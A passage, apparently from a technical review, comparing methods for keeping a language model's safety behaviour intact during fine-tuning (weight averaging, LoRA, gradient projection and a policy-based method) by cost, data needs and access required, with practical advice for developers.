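| Averaged weights | General and safety tests to choose α | Almost none after tuning | Both sets of weights |
| LoRA | None | Less memory than full tuning | Weights, or a service that offers LoRA |
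| Projection | 400 general examples | 1.6 times plain tuning | Gradients at every step |
| PolicyAlign | A written policy, but no target answers | About 10 GPU hours for 7 billion weights | Weights and token probabilities |

The timings for general data and projection come from Sun and colleagues. Their plain tuning on target answers took 1 hour 49 minutes. Projection used about a tenth more text than plain tuning, and most of the extra time went into computing reference gradients.

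Many developers tune a model through a company's online service and never see its weights. They can change only the data and sometimes the learning rate, so they can't use averaging, projection or the full form of PolicyAlign. They could still borrow one idea from PolicyAlign. They would give the model a written policy, have it answer each safety request under that policy, check the answers, and then train it on those answers without the policy. This is close to the missing baseline, so its effect on general ability is unknown.

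For developers who have the weights, averaging is the easiest remedy to try after the damage is done, because it needs no further training. Projection looks better when safety has to stay high, but the developer must choose reference examples before training, and abilities those examples don't cover may still suffer.
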